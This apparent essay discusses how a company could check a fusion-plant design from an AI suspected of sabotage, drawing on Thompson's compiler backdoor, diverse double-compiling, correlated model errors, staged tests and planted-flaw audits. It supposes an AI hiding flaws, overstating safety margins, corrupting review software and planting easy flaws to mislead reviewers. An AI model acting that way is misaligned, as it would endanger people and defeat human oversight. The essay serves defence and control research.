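The recalculation has to be independent in every respect that matters. If the engineers take the strength of the material from the AI's report, they will reproduce any error in that figure. Using the same software can be just as dangerous. The Hacker News (2026) describes fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It also spread from computer to computer, and the researchers who analysed it think the attackers wanted computers throughout a facility to produce equivalent wrong results. An engineer there who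 repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer would have got a matching result.

People who work separately can still make the same mistake. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several developers each write a program from the same specification. They ran the programs on a million test inputs. When one program failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it than chance would predict. One plausible reason is that some parts of a specification are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. Engineers who recalculate a margin for the plant could likewise all use a standard formula that doesn't hold under fusion conditions.

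### Thompson's compiler attack

In response to an attack on compilers, computer scientists have worked out in detail how to check something against an independent source. A compiler produces an executable, the instructions that the computer runs. Programmers often write a language's compiler in that same language, so they need an existing compiler to produce the next one.

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how information can survive in a compiler's executable after it has disappeared from the source. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The installed compiler translates `\v` into 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source no longer contains the number, but the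 executable of every later compiler still does.

Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used the same effect for sabotage:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling it.
3. Compile this source with a clean compiler and install the resulting executable.
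4. Delete both additions from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the installed version puts both additions into the new one. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code. His example was a compiler, but he pointed out that other programs that process programs, or even a processor's low-level instructions, could serve the same purpose.

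The company could face a similar problem if the AI had also written the simulation software that the reviewers use to check the design for sabotage. The drawings could be exactly what the AI claims they are, while the simulator overstates the margin.

### Diverse double-compiling

In 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer suggested a defence in a very short online post. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and proved that it works when they hold. It requires a second compiler, from another source, that can compile the suspect compiler's source code.

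Call the suspect executable $A$, its source code $s$ and the second compiler $T$. In the simplest case, $A$'s makers say that they produced it by compiling $s$ with a compiler that was itself built from $s$. The tester then takes three steps:

1. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get a new compiler, $B$.
2. Compile $s$ again, this time with $B$, to get $C$.
3. Compare $C$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$B$ will not match $A$, because two compilers almost never turn a large program into the same instructions. But if $T$ is sound, $B$ behaves as the source code prescribes. Wheeler illustrates this with a one-line program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Different compilers turn it into different instructions, but both versions print 4. Likewise, $B$ should produce the same output as any other correct version of the compiler. When $B$ compiles $s$, the output is $C$. If the makers' account of $A$ is true, $C$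 and $A$ will be identical. If $A$ contains Thompson's attack, $C$ won't, and comparing them will reveal a difference.

Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted. Another was GCC, which he later used against underhanded code. To test GCC, he used Intel's compiler as $T$, and the result matched bit for bit.

$T$ can be slow and produce slow programs, since it only has to compile one thing. It can even contain sabotage, as long as this doesn't affect the test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in ways that had the same effect on $s$. The attacker usually doesn't know which second compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can repeat the test with others or write one in secret. Wheeler notes that defenders usually have to protect many things while the attacker needs to break only one, and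 that the reverse is true here.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. If the source contains a planted flaw, both executables will contain it, so somebody still has to review the source. A mismatch can also occur without sabotage. In a small compiler called tcc, values that the program never set made the results vary.

An attacker can also exploit gaps between tests by adding the attack to the source of one version of a compiler and removing it from the next. The later version's executable may still carry the attack, although its source is clean. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every version before using it to compile anything. Similarly, a company that reviews only the AI's first and last drafts could miss a flaw that entered its software or data in between.

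### A second design from an unrelated source

If the company asked another AI or a team of engineers to design a fusion plant too, the two designs could differ in almost every part and both be sound. A difference between them is therefore not evidence of sabotage in the way that a mismatch between $A$ and $C$ is. Wheeler ran into a milder form of this problem when he considered applying his method to chips, because real chips have small defects and even two made from the same plan are never exactly alike.

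A better use of the second source is to ask it questions that have one right answer, such as what load would break a particular part, made of a particular material, at a particular temperature. If one AI answers 300 tonnes and the other 120, at least one of them is wrong, and engineers can find out which. But the company must choose the questions, and it might not ask about the calculation that contains the flaw.

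A second complete design can still help reviewers find such questions. If it uses a much thicker part than the first does for a similar load, they can ask why. The company could also build the second design if it rejects the first.

Finding an unrelated AI may be difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using models from different developers may not help much. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge, although it covered only two of that kind.

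A weaker model can therefore be a useful addition. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the amount of independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group, 93.3% against 91.5%. But a company worried about sabotage shouldn't rely on a majority vote. If even one small model out of eleven flags a margin as possibly wrong, an engineer should check it.

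These studies measured accidental errors. Two models can make many of the same accidental errors without both aiming to sabotage a power plant, and two unrelated saboteurs would be unlikely to overstate the same margin by the same amount. An honest second model could therefore expose the flaw even if it is closely related to the first, unless the flaw is of a kind it tends to miss. The comparison is much less useful if both models learned their aims from the same source, for instance because one helped train the other.

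### Staged physical tests

Physical tests do not require anyone to understand the design. To check the overstated margin, engineers can build the part and load it until it breaks. If the AI claimed the part would bear three times its normal load and it breaks at 1.2 times, the claim is false, even if the calculation looked convincing.

The company could test the plant in stages, each designed so that a failure would do little harm. It could begin with material samples and single parts, then test whole systems such as the cooling, and finally run the complete plant at low power. The engineers would raise the power only after inspecting the parts and comparing their measurements with the AI's predictions. If a part runs hotter than predicted, they should find out why, even if nothing has broken.

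A part can be strong when new and weaken much too soon, like the propeller in *dr0wned*. A test rig may be unable to reproduce several years inside a fusion plant. Engineers can speed up ageing with more heat or heavier loads, but then they have to assume that the part ages as it would in normal use. For unfamiliar materials, that assumption may come from the AI.

Testing the whole plant is harder still, because the company can't run it until it breaks. If a flaw has a 1% chance of causing a failure on any given day, the company would have to run the plant for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it cause one ($0.99^{298} \approx 0.05$). If the flaw is triggered only by a combination of conditions that doesn't occur during the trial, even several years of running might not reveal it. The company's engineers should therefore choose the tests themselves and keep them secret from the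 AI, which could otherwise design a flaw that they would miss.

### Planting known flaws to measure the reviewers

All of these measures leave the company unsure how good its reviewers are. It could find out by running its own seeded-flaw experiment on the AI's design. *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggests giving the AI smaller tasks, such as building the auxiliary power system, instead of requesting a whole fusion reactor at once, and having people check each one. A separate team could then slip work with planted flaws into the reviewers' queue. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether the screeners notice.

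Suppose the team plants 20 flaws and the reviewers find 16 of them, a detection rate of 80%. The reviewers also find 12 flaws that the team did not plant. If those are as hard to find as the planted ones, the design contained about $12 / 0.8 = 15$ of them, and about three remain. But with only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the AI's flaws are as easy to find as the team's. An AI that can design a fusion plant can probably hide a flaw in it better than the company's team can, so 80% would be an upper estimate for the AI's flaws. The team could ask another AI, or even the suspect one, to plant flaws that are harder to find. But a misaligned AI could deliberately plant easy ones, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

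A bad result from this experiment is more trustworthy than a good one. Reviewers who find only five of 20 flaws planted by their own colleagues are unlikely to do better at finding any flaws the AI has hidden, and the company learns this before it has built anything. Planted flaws may also give reviewers practice and keep them alert during months of reading pages without flaws. Wheeler found that underhanded programs became easier to see through as he studied more of them, though he noted that his examples happened to run from hardest to easiest.

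The team must record every flaw it plants, keep that record where the reviewers can't access it, and remove all the planted flaws before construction. The company should then compare the corrected drawings with the AI's originals. This can reveal any of the team's changes that remain, but not flaws that the AI introduced.
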